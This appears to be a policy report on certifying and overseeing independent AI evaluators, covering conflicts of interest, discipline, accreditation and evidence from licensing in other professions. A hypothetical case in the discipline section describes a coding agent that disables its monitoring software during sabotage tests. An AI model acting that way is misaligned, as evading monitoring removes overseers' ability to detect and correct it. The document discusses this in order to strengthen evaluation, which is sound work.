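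With short terms, one missed renewal could leave a small firm unable to sign biosecurity reports. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the firm could also lose its IVO status. For 60 days after expiry, the body could let the evaluator sign with a countersignature from someone whose endorsement is current. Its public register should list her endorsement as expired, so that nobody confuses a late renewal with removal for misconduct.

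The certifying body would also earn a fee from every update, which would give it a reason to announce too many. It could publish the panel's reasons for each update and charge only what the update costs to run. A limit of two updates a year would help, with an exception for dangers that have already harmed someone outside a test.

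## Running the scheme: independence, discipline and oversight of the certifying body

An evaluator who passes every examination and renews on time can still leave the worst result out of her report. Developers often pay for evaluations, decide who may see an unreleased model and hire from the small pool of people who conduct evaluations. NPR describes a lopsided balance of power between outside evaluators and the companies they assess. A certifying body therefore needs rules about its certificate holders' money and careers as well as their skills, and it needs oversight itself.

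### How money and access affect findings

An evaluator who hopes the developer will invite her back can describe a worrying result as inconclusive without anyone asking her to, and readers outside her team will probably never know.

Accountants have faced the same conflict of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved its misleading accounts.

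Clients can also shop around. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that couldn't get the top rating for its securities from one rating agency would go to another. They propose a compulsory fund for AI evaluation. Companies would pay into it, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right expertise.

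Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a version that needs no new law, in which the leading companies would pool their money and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start the fund. This would be quicker to set up, but a company that disliked the findings could stop paying. Neither fund would stop an evaluator from wanting a job at the developer, so individuals need rules too.

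### Rules for individual evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. AEF-1 is mainly a standard for organisations, but one of its rules applies to individuals. Kalkar and colleagues report that anyone who directly holds shares in a company, or whose immediate family does, should withdraw from evaluating it.

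AEF-1 also prohibits payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence on the developer. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, discloses in its public reports whether a developer paid for an assessment. It sometimes asks for-profit companies to cover its costs and sometimes takes no money.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest two more rules already used in nuclear power, banking supervision and auditing. Evaluators could rotate, so that the same people don't review a developer every time. They could also have to wait out a cooling-off period before taking a job at a company they had assessed or at one of its rivals. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, so a developer's recent employees would also have to wait before auditing it.

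| Pressure on the evaluator | Proposed rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the developer | Withdraw from the evaluation | Excludes many experts |
| A reward for a good result | No pay that depends on findings | She may still hope for future work |
| A job at the developer | Cooling-off period | Discourages people from becoming evaluators |
| Friendship with the developer's staff | Rotation | Her replacement has to learn the developer's systems |
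| Paid advice to the developer | No advisory work for companies under evaluation | Small firms lose income |
| Other ties | Disclosure | Readers have to judge how much a tie matters |

A cooling-off period can easily be too broad. If a lead evaluator assessed four developers in a year, she could not join four of her most likely next employers until the period ended. The certifying body could limit the rule to 12 months and to people who sign reports or write their conclusions. That would still be stricter than California's AB 1405, which lets evaluators begin job talks as soon as their part in an audit ends.

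*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 has serious gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In the paper's fictional example, a man starts an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to found an evaluation organisation. While he is evaluating her company, she offers him a job at four times his salary.

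Whether the sister's shares would matter depends on the definition of "immediate family". American audit rules use the term for a spouse, partner or dependant, and put brothers and sisters in a wider category. A certifying body should list the relatives its rule covers.

Most of these gaps are easy to close. The body could require a declaration every year and before each evaluation, covering jobs and consulting from the past two years, shares held by close relatives, and any approach about a job. American audit firms already describe their relationships with a client in writing before they accept the work and again each year.

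Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. A declaration wouldn't help, because every evaluator would have to declare the same hope of being invited back. The remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose the evaluator, as the compulsory fund would.

### Experts who own shares in the developers

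Many of the people who know frontier models best own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding all shareholders could leave too few qualified auditors. Former employees of private companies may also be unable to sell their shares at short notice.

Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which lead auditors could not hold direct shares in the company they audit and would have to disclose indirect ones, such as those held through an investment fund. Other team members could keep their shares if they disclosed them. Someone who had recently left the company could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task. The stricter AEF-1 rule excludes any direct shareholder from the evaluation.

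The size of the holding matters. If an evaluator owns $2 million of a developer's shares and her report lowers their value by 1%, she loses $20,000. If she instead has $300,000 in an index fund with 5% of its money in that developer, she loses $150 from the same fall. A sensible rule would ignore the fund but disqualify anyone who owns the shares and could affect the evaluation's conclusion.

A virologist who decides whether a vague answer counts as dangerous may affect the result more than the lead auditor who signs the report. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead could be a front for a subcontractor who does the real work, and suggest that requiring the lead's signature may help. A certifying body could go further and bar anyone who owns shares in the developer from scoring answers, interpreting results and drafting conclusions. Shareholders could still explain how the developer's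 systems work or help to seal the test environment. The same rule should cover shares in a competitor, because their owner might profit from an unfairly harsh report.

### From complaint to public record

Medical boards deal with misconduct in stages. A patient, colleague or hospital complains, and the board's staff check whether the board has authority over the matter. They then collect records and ask an independent doctor to review the care. Most complaints end there or in a settlement. Otherwise, the board brings charges, which the doctor can answer at a hearing, usually with a lawyer. Sanctions range from a reprimand to supervised practice, suspension or loss of the licence. The board can suspend a dangerous doctor before the hearing. American psychology boards work in much the same way.

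In Britain, the General Medical Council investigates doctors and brings cases against them, but a tribunal service that makes its own decisions hears those cases. Each panel includes at least one doctor and one non-doctor.

Suppose an evaluator tests a coding agent for sabotage in 12 scenarios, with 40 runs of each. The agent behaves well in 11 scenarios, but in the twelfth it switches off its monitoring software in 6 of the 40 runs. Her signed report describes only those 11 scenarios and concludes that the team "found no sabotage". A colleague sends the certifying body the log number of the omitted test.

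The body first confirms that the evaluator holds its certificate and that leaving out the test would break its rules. It keeps the colleague's name confidential where possible. It immediately tells the evaluator's firm that the report may be wrong, because the developer could release the agent months before a hearing. Until the case ends, another certified evaluator must countersign her reports.

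Two investigators, one of them a technical expert from an unrelated organisation, compare the report with the original test plan, the logs and the drafts. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators submit a plan before they start and document any changes to it, which would make a missing scenario easy to spot.

The investigators also have to find out who removed the result. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, the terms let OpenAI redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. An evaluator working under such terms can't always publish what she found, but she can refuse to sign a conclusion that the hidden evidence contradicts. SecureBio lets developers ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable results, and tells readers whether any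 redactions materially affect its conclusions.

| What the investigators find | Reasonable outcome |
|---|---|
| The scenario was faulty, and she recorded this before seeing the results | No sanction; advice to list discarded tests in future |
| The developer redacted the scenario, and she warned readers that this affected the conclusion | No sanction |
| She left it out by mistake and published a correction when told | Warning |
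| The developer redacted it, and she signed "found no sabotage" anyway | Suspension, then a period of countersigned reports |
| She left it out to keep the client | Long suspension or loss of the certificate |
| She also altered the logs or punished the colleague | Loss of the certificate |

She could have misled readers without leaving out any results. Reporting six failures in 480 runs, a rate of 1.25%, would have made the problem sound much milder than reporting a rate of 15% in one scenario. The certifying body's rules should therefore cover misleading summaries as well as missing results.

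If an evaluator contests a misconduct charge, a panel that took no part in the investigation hears the case. Most of the panel's members should come from outside AI evaluation, because the profession is so small that insiders may be her friends or competitors. The panel can discuss the developer's secrets in private but should publish its decision and reasons. British medical tribunals decide whether misconduct is more likely than not, while California requires stronger proof before it takes away a doctor's licence. The British standard suits a voluntary certificate, since an evaluator who loses one may still work. If the law required the certificate, the certifying body would have reason to require stronger proof.

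The public register should show the sanction and link to the decision, and the certifying body should inform similar bodies in other countries. American medicine has a national database of disciplinary actions because doctors who lost a licence in one state used to start practising again in another.

Unlike state medical boards, a private certifying body has no legal power to demand records. It can require evaluators to cooperate as a condition of certification, but the evaluation logs may belong to a developer that won't release them. Evaluation contracts should therefore let the body's investigators inspect relevant records in confidence. A developer might also file a complaint to punish an evaluator for an unfavourable finding. The body could discourage this by publishing how many complaints each developer files and how many of them are upheld.

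### Who should issue the certificate

If an IVO's official status depended on having certified staff and it ran the examination itself, it would have a reason to pass its own staff. A trade association of IVOs would have a weaker form of the same conflict, as would the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members employ many of the likely candidates. The Forum could supply people to write examination tasks, but it shouldn't decide who passes.

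A company that sells training has a different conflict of interest. It wants its students to pass, and it earns more if candidates believe its course is the easiest route to certification.

The safest choice of certifying body is a separate non-profit that neither evaluates models nor sells courses. It doesn't have to be part of a government. Kalkar and colleagues point to ABET, a non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees using published criteria, expert reviewers and formal appeals. A new body could save money by hiring an existing examination company for the written exam and appointing a disciplinary panel for each case.

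### What the 2026 revision of ISO/IEC 17024 changes

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people, allowed one organisation to sell both training and certification but treated this as a threat to impartiality. The organisation could not require candidates to take its own course if an equivalent one existed, and trainers normally had to wait two years before examining someone they had taught.

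ISO published a new edition of ISO/IEC 17024 on 31 March 2026. Melconian (2026), in *ISO/IEC 17024:2026*, reports that the new edition strengthens the safeguards on impartiality and conflicts of interest. It also gives more detail on staff competence, examinations, appeals and complaints, and recognises remote examinations more clearly.

The new edition is also the first standard in its family to deal with AI. *AI and the Revised ISO/IEC 17024*, from the American accreditor ANAB, lists four areas where the new requirements may apply: designing the scheme, assessing candidates, supervising them remotely, and handling complaints and appeals. Melconian expects accreditors to ask who oversees the certifying body's AI, whether candidates know where the body uses it, and whether experts review the questions it writes. The body remains accountable for AI it buys from someone else.

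A certifying body that used an AI judge to mark its practical examination would have to check the judge's marks against those of human markers. It would also have to notice if the supplier changed the model between sittings, since candidates with equally good answers might then get different marks.

From October 2027, ANAB will assess the bodies it already accredits against the new edition, and they have until 31 March 2029 to complete the change. Until then, accredited bodies may issue certificates under different editions, so a buyer should ask which edition applies.

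The National Commission for Certifying Agencies' standards for American programmes also require a programme to make certification decisions without undue influence, including from a parent organisation, to keep certification separate from training, and to give at least one member of the public a vote on its governing body. If the other members of an AI evaluation scheme's board were friends, one public member could not outvote them.

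Accreditation under either standard shows that a body follows suitable procedures, but not that it examines the right skills or that a particular certificate holder does good work. PECB's accredited Lead Auditor certificate, for example, is for people who may never run a model. An accreditor's assessor may be an expert in examinations but not know whether a planted sabotage task resembles anything a real model would do. The certifying body should ask outside specialists to try its practical tasks, and publish their criticisms along with its accreditation.

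### An auditor of auditors

After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. It is a non-profit that sets auditing standards, inspects firms' work and punishes violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government regulator, supervises the board, and listed companies and stockbrokers fund it through compulsory fees.

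Researchers have proposed similar bodies for AI since at least 2024. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) called for an EU taskforce that would vet outside evaluators, set standards for their conduct and periodically review their fitness. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need government approval. It could accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them and revoke their credentials. As a non-profit, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it hire people who understand the work.

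In the system Kalkar and colleagues describe, an overseer inspecting an IVO would accept its work, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. If a conclusion lacked support, the IVO would have to repeat the analysis or do more tests at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures would stop it from taking new work and put its official status under review.

The PCAOB is a less exact model for certifying individuals. It registers audit firms and can bar people from working for them, but American states license the accountants. An AI overseer could divide the work in the same way, inspecting firms and referring suspected misconduct to the certifying body. If the overseer also issued certificates, its inspections might reveal that it had certified an incompetent evaluator.

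Brundage and colleagues suggest that an overseer could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. For AI, a different result wouldn't necessarily show that the first team was wrong. If one team saw misbehaviour in nine of 43 runs, as AISI did with Mythos 5, a second team using the same method could see it in about 2 to 16. The model may also have changed or gone out of use.

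It would often be cheaper and more informative to give the second team the original transcripts and ask for its conclusion before it sees the first team's report. This would show whether the first team ignored a result or exaggerated a claim, but not whether its elicitation was weak. To check elicitation, the overseer would need developers to keep the tested version of a model available for perhaps a year.

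### Who might capture the certifying body

Developers could gain influence over a certifying body through its funding, its staff's career hopes and its need for models to use in examinations. Compulsory funding did not protect the PCAOB from similar influence. Between 2015 and 2017, the accountancy firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Former PCAOB staff brought some of the information with them when they joined the firm, and a serving employee who wanted a job there leaked more. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A certifying body for AI evaluators should therefore apply cooling-off periods to its own examiners and investigators.

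Established evaluators could also capture the certifying body and keep out competitors by making the examination harder than the work requires. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which had told people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. The court held that because practising dentists controlled the board, it could be immune from competition law only if the state actively supervised it. Brundage and colleagues want significant representation on the overseer's board from outside the AI and auditing industries. The certifying body needs outside members at least as much, because it decides who may compete.

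Government oversight can protect the body from both groups but can also expose it to political pressure. In 2021 and 2025, the PCAOB's chair lost the post within months of a change of president. An overseer of AI evaluators could face the same pressure if a government wanted lenient reports on a company it favoured or harsh ones on a company it disliked. Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove board members. No single government could then replace the whole board, but rival governments might disagree about every appointment. A certifying body can protect itself more simply with fixed terms for board members and several sources of income.

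Capture by one school of thought is harder to see, because the people involved may be honest and have no financial interest in a result. Bak-Coleman argues that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's members grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning about an ideological "monoculture". They have a position in this dispute themselves, as they want more attention paid to everyday harms and two of them organise a programme that tests AI in real use.

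Examiners' shared beliefs could unintentionally affect an examination. Examiners who worry most about sabotage might write five tasks about it and none about a chatbot that wrongly tells people they can't claim a benefit. That would be reasonable for a certificate in frontier risks if its title made the limit clear, but wrong for a general certificate. Examiners might also give higher marks to candidates who sound as alarmed, or as sceptical, as they are.

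Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators will have opinions, but expect them to keep those opinions from deciding the result in advance. They concede that disclosure and withdrawal work better for financial interests than for beliefs, and call for more research. Asking candidates what they think about AI risk would be intrusive, and candidates would soon learn which answer was expected. The certifying body could instead test its examiners by giving them two reports of equal quality, one concluding that a model is dangerous and the other that it isn't, and comparing the marks. If the reports that found danger scored consistently higher across many such pairs, the body would need to retrain its examiners or recruit some who disagree with them.

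## Whether credentials improve the work, and what they cost

A certifying body can be independent and well run without making evaluations better. Nobody appears to have tested whether a credential improves AI evaluation, so the evidence has to come from older professions. In those professions, people with better examination results tend to do better work, but researchers have found much less evidence that stricter licensing laws help the public.

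### What examination scores predict

Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007), in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, followed 3,424 doctors who took Canada's clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and then worked in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005 patients had filed 1,116 complaints, and regulators judged 696 of them valid. The quarter of doctors with the lowest communication marks had 4.26 valid complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 for the quarter with the highest. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as sex and specialty, the lowest quarter's rate was 52% higher. Even doctors in the lowest quarter averaged less than one valid complaint in 20 years, so a low mark is weak evidence about any one doctor.

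Other parts of the examination, and an earlier written one, varied widely in what they predicted.

| What the doctors did | Rise in valid complaints when the mark falls by two standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Made decisions in 36 to 40 written cases | 51% |
| Communicated with patients in three or four observed cases | 38% |
| Answered about 450 multiple-choice questions | 25% |
| Took histories and examined patients in observed cases | None |
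| Wrote short answers about diagnosis and treatment after observed cases | None |

The written cases did best, although observed cases are closer to the job. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest this is because the written cases focused on decisions that doctors often get wrong and that affect patients. Examiners of AI evaluators could choose tasks the same way. Giving a candidate a live model may achieve little unless the task depends on a decision that real evaluators get wrong, such as when to stop elicitation.

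Higher exam scores are also associated with fewer patient deaths. Norcini and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, examined 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attacks and heart failure. The 2,525 doctors in charge had all trained abroad and taken the clinical knowledge part of the USMLE. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 4% lower risk of death (for example, 48 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 50), after adjustment for the severity of the illness and for differences between doctors and hospitals. USMLE's *New Study* (2023) reports the same pattern for more than 1,750 doctors and nearly 200,000 hospital stays, but doesn't give the size of the effect.

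All three studies found correlations, but doctors with better marks may also have had better training or colleagues. An examination could still protect patients without improving any doctor, by keeping out people who would have harmed them. Studies of practising doctors can hardly test this, because nearly all practising doctors passed the examination. Fifty-two of the Canadian doctors never passed the clinical skills examination but got licences while the rules were changing. At the average rate, the group would have had about ten valid complaints, too few to compare with those of other doctors.

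### Whether stricter licensing laws help

*Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) used the dental health of new US Air Force recruits to compare states with strict and lenient rules for dentists. The strictest states passed fewer than 80% of candidates and made it hard for dentists from other states to practise, while the most lenient passed more than 90% and were more open to them. NBER's *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health* (1997) describes an earlier version of the study.

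Recruits from states with strict dental licensing rules had no healthier teeth than recruits from lenient states. But moving from the most lenient rules to the strictest would raise dental prices by 14% to 16%, and dentists in strict states earned 10% more. This is also a correlation, since states differ in other ways that affect teeth. Every state licensed its dentists, so the study can't show what would happen without licensing. It does suggest that making an existing entry standard harder to meet can raise prices without improving results.

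Reviews of other occupations reach similar conclusions. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020), which favours loosening licensing rules, cites a count of 19 studies. Three found that licensing improved results for consumers, four found that it worsened them, and 12 were unclear, mixed or neutral. IZA World of Labor also finds little evidence that licensing improves quality, health or safety in developed countries.

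Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, used an economic model to weigh the benefits and costs of licensing in occupations that some states license and others don't. They found that licensing raised wages, reduced employment, and destroyed on average 12% of the total benefit that workers and consumers get from an occupation. Consumers seemed to value licensed services more, which made up for 80% of the higher prices. The effects looked better in occupations that more states license, so the average may be a poor guide to jobs where mistakes are very dangerous.

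The Institute for Justice opposes licensing, but its *Steep Consumer and Economic Costs With Limited Benefits* acknowledges evidence that licensing midwives in the early 20th century reduced deaths among mothers and babies. This is one of the better results in favor of licensing. Many midwives then had no formal training, so they may be a closer parallel to AI evaluators than modern dentists are. Introducing a minimum standard where none existed can remove more incompetent people than tightening an existing one.

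### Inspection, training and pay

Research on the PCAOB, the American regulator of company auditors, offers some support for checking people's work after they qualify. Some foreign governments don't let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even when those auditors' clients sell shares in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with ones the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors subject to inspection more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls and warned that a client might not survive, and their clients manipulated profits less.

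Lamoreaux found an association, and one of these three measures, warnings about a client's survival, is doubtful. Aobdia, in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, used PCAOB inspection data and found that audits with such a warning were more likely to be deficient. Inspection reports may also be less informative about the biggest firms. Zhang and Gunny, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, found that when a smaller firm, which the PCAOB inspects every three years, received a very bad report, its clients were more likely to correct their accounts later. For the largest firms, which the PCAOB inspects every year, the results conflicted.

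An overseer's standards can also change. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits it inspected at the four largest firms in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) points out that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025. The SEC had meanwhile replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The firms may have improved, or the board may have removed findings that its staff proposed, but the public can't tell which because the process is confidential.

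Two randomised trials give stronger evidence. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-year trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the companies they audited. In the other trial, training and peer review made food safety inspectors more accurate and consistent. Inspectors who saw the same conditions had previously disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Both changes can be made without certifying anyone, though a certifying body could require the training.

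### Why the evidence may not transfer

Patients can complain about the doctor who treated them, but harm from an AI model is hard to trace to an evaluator. The victim probably won't know that anyone tested the model, and the developer may have changed it after the evaluation or ignored the evaluator's advice.

Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, distinguish qualities that outsiders can discover by observing a product many times, such as bias in an AI system, from qualities that only insiders can see, such as how thoroughly somebody tested the system. Complaints therefore can't do for AI evaluation what they did for the Canadian study.

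The profession is also too small for such a study. The Canadian doctors had a combined 22,585 years of practice. Five hundred AI evaluators would need about 45 years to match that, and the models they tested at the end would have little in common with those they tested at the start.

However, examinations might separate good AI evaluators from bad ones more easily than they separate doctors. The doctors in these studies had all finished medical school, which had already screened out many of the weakest candidates. AI evaluation has no comparable screening, so its candidates probably differ more in ability.

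### What a compulsory credential would cost

The most serious drawback of requiring credentials is losing evaluators. Suppose 200 evaluators, 120 of them competent, each test a different model that has a dangerous flaw. Competent evaluators find the flaw 60% of the time, and the others find it 20% of the time. The government then requires a certificate, and 85% of the competent evaluators and 20% of the rest pass the examination.

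| | Without the requirement | With the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 200 | 118 |
| Flaws found | 88 | 64 |
| Reports that miss a flaw | 112 | 54 |
| Models that nobody tests | 0 | 82 |

With the requirement, evaluators find 55% of the flaws in the models they test, up from 44%, but they find 24 fewer flaws in total because they test fewer models. The requirement would be worthwhile if developers held back the 82 untested models, and harmful if they released them anyway. Letting uncertified people work under a certified lead would avoid much of the loss.

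A shortage can become permanent if the profession controls how many people enter it. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing* (2026) cites figures showing that the American population grew by 50% between 1980 and 2025, while first-year places at schools that award the MD grew by only 34%. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for every place. Doctors have good reasons to want high standards, but they also earn more when there are fewer doctors.

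Credentials can raise prices by making evaluators scarce. According to Econlib, licensing raises prices by 3% to 13% across occupations, which would add $6,000 to $26,000 to a $200,000 evaluation. A large developer would hardly notice, but a university that wanted an independent test of a public model might give up. Something similar may have happened in childcare. The Institute for Justice cites research that some licensing rules reduced the number of centres in poorer areas, while families in richer areas had better ones to choose from.

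A credential could also exclude academics, journalists and campaigners, who have found flaws that official testers missed. Raji and colleagues give the example of facial recognition. The US government's standards institute regularly tested these systems but didn't measure how accuracy varied between demographic groups until outside researchers published an audit called Gender Shades. For years, it had missed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

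Outsiders already take legal risks to do this work. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying how it delivers advertisements. If certificates became common, a company could also object that its critics weren't certified. Brundage and colleagues propose legal "safe harbours", which would protect good-faith testers of AI from lawsuits and account suspensions if they follow good practice, such as disclosing flaws responsibly. A legislature that adopted the idea should keep that condition rather than require a certificate instead.

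A credential can also spread one method through the whole profession. Suppose two evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw. Both will miss it 9% of the time if they work in unrelated ways, but that could rise to nearly 30% if they learned the same routine for the same examination. Raji and colleagues report mixed evidence from accounting on how detailed the rules should be. Auditors in Belgium made fewer errors after their standards became more rule-based, but very detailed standards can lead auditors to follow a checklist mechanically and stop developing their own judgement.

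### The case for accreditation over licensing

Raji and colleagues recommend training, common standards and accreditation for outside AI auditors, but not a strict licence. They use "accreditation" for recognition by a non-governmental body, which for an individual would be a certificate. They give three reasons:

- demand for AI audits is likely to grow quickly, and there is substantial evidence that licensing reduces supply;
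- governments don't have enough experts to inspect AI systems themselves;
- a government can still oversee accredited auditors, as the PCAOB began to do after Enron.

They also want certification to be open to law firms, journalists and public-interest groups, because academics tend to choose questions that are new to research and may neglect questions that matter to the people affected.

Their evidence is better for some of these recommendations than for others. The trial with food inspectors supports training, and several studies of accountants found that changing the licensing requirements made no meaningful difference to quality. Their evidence on accreditation mainly shows that it is common wherever companies choose their own auditors. Governments have hired more AI experts since 2022, though far too few to do all the testing. The first reason remains the strongest while evaluators are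 so scarce.

### Whether credentials create false assurance

A weak certificate can do harm even if it is voluntary. A buyer who reads that a model "poses no meaningful risk" may ask who tested it and how, but may not if a certified evaluator has signed the report.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (July 2026), the policy analyst Keller Scholl objects to government-licensed IVOs by comparing them with the credit rating agencies, whose clients shopped around before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies also had official recognition, but the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened an agency's survival. Scholl expects IVOs to behave the same way, meeting the government's minimum rules as quickly and cheaply as they can.

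This argument weakens the case for a personal credential more than Scholl suggests. Even if an analyst at a rating agency could see that a package of loans didn't deserve the top rating, the bank would still get that rating from another agency. An examination in credit analysis would not have helped. Certifying AI evaluators' skills won't help either if developers can choose the most lenient certified evaluator.

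Supporters of independent verification reply that governments can change the incentives. Andrew Freedman of Fathom would have a government set the safety results that IVOs must achieve and withdraw the licences of those that fail. Brundage and colleagues would add an overseer for the auditors and standard contract terms, so that a company can't look for an auditor who will give it favourable terms. Each report would state how much assurance it gives and what the auditor couldn't examine, and its findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed. They also point out that without audits, outsiders must rely on what the companies say or on weak signals such as how trustworthy the managers seem.

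Scholl considers assigning evaluators at random as a remedy, but objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to make IVOs improve their methods. Evaluators could still compete, though, if those who found a larger share of planted flaws got more assignments. The trial with environmental auditors also suggests that changing who pays can make reports more accurate.

The objection is therefore strongest against a credential that a government or company adopts on its own. An overseer that withdraws licences only after a disaster would have much the same weakness as the penalties for rating agencies. It needs to find bad work earlier, which requires measurements that can be made before any harm occurs.

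### How a scheme could measure its own success

One measure is whether evaluators reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that funders use it to judge the quality of audits. Suppose two evaluators each read the transcripts from 50 tests and decide whether they support the developer's claim. They agree on 42, or 84%. But if each accepts the claim 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

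(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

The evaluators agreed 84% of the time, but they achieved only half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The certifying body could compare agreement beyond chance among certified evaluators with that among uncertified ones. The body shouldn't aim for perfect agreement, because evaluators who learned the same mistake would also agree.

The body therefore also needs cases with known answers. It could plant flaws in some models, mix them with sound models to count false alarms, and compare how many flaws certified and uncertified evaluators find. If one group finds 70% of the flaws and the other 50%, the body would need about 90 attempts from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if each person made several attempts, because a careless evaluator who misses one flaw will probably miss others.

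Under a voluntary scheme, people who fail the examination can keep working, so the certifying body could make a comparison that the medical studies couldn't. A year later, it could test how well those who passed and those who failed find planted flaws. If those who failed did just as well, the examination would be excluding people for no good reason. The body should also run this test before it issues any certificates, or it won't know whether evaluators have improved since. If too many people apply for its first training course, it could draw lots for the places and later compare those who got in with those who didn't.

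A third measure is how often a second team disagrees when it repeats an evaluation with the same access. The overseer should choose these evaluations at random, because a sample of complaints would exaggerate the failure rate. Repeats are expensive, and a few of them can't establish a precise rate. If the second team reached a materially different conclusion in two of ten cases, the true rate could be from about 3% to 56%. In the first years, the overseer would learn more from finding out why the teams disagreed than from the rate itself.

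The planted flaws can also show whether the overseer has become lenient, which nobody outside the PCAOB can tell from its falling deficiency rate. If inspectors reported fewer faults each year but evaluators got no better at finding planted flaws of the same difficulty, the inspectors would probably have relaxed their standards.

The certifying body should measure the drawbacks of certification just as carefully. Brundage and colleagues call for regular public figures on how much auditing capacity exists and how fast it is growing. The certifying body could add the fees evaluators charge, how long developers wait for an evaluator, and how many academics and small organisations stop doing evaluations after the certificate is introduced.
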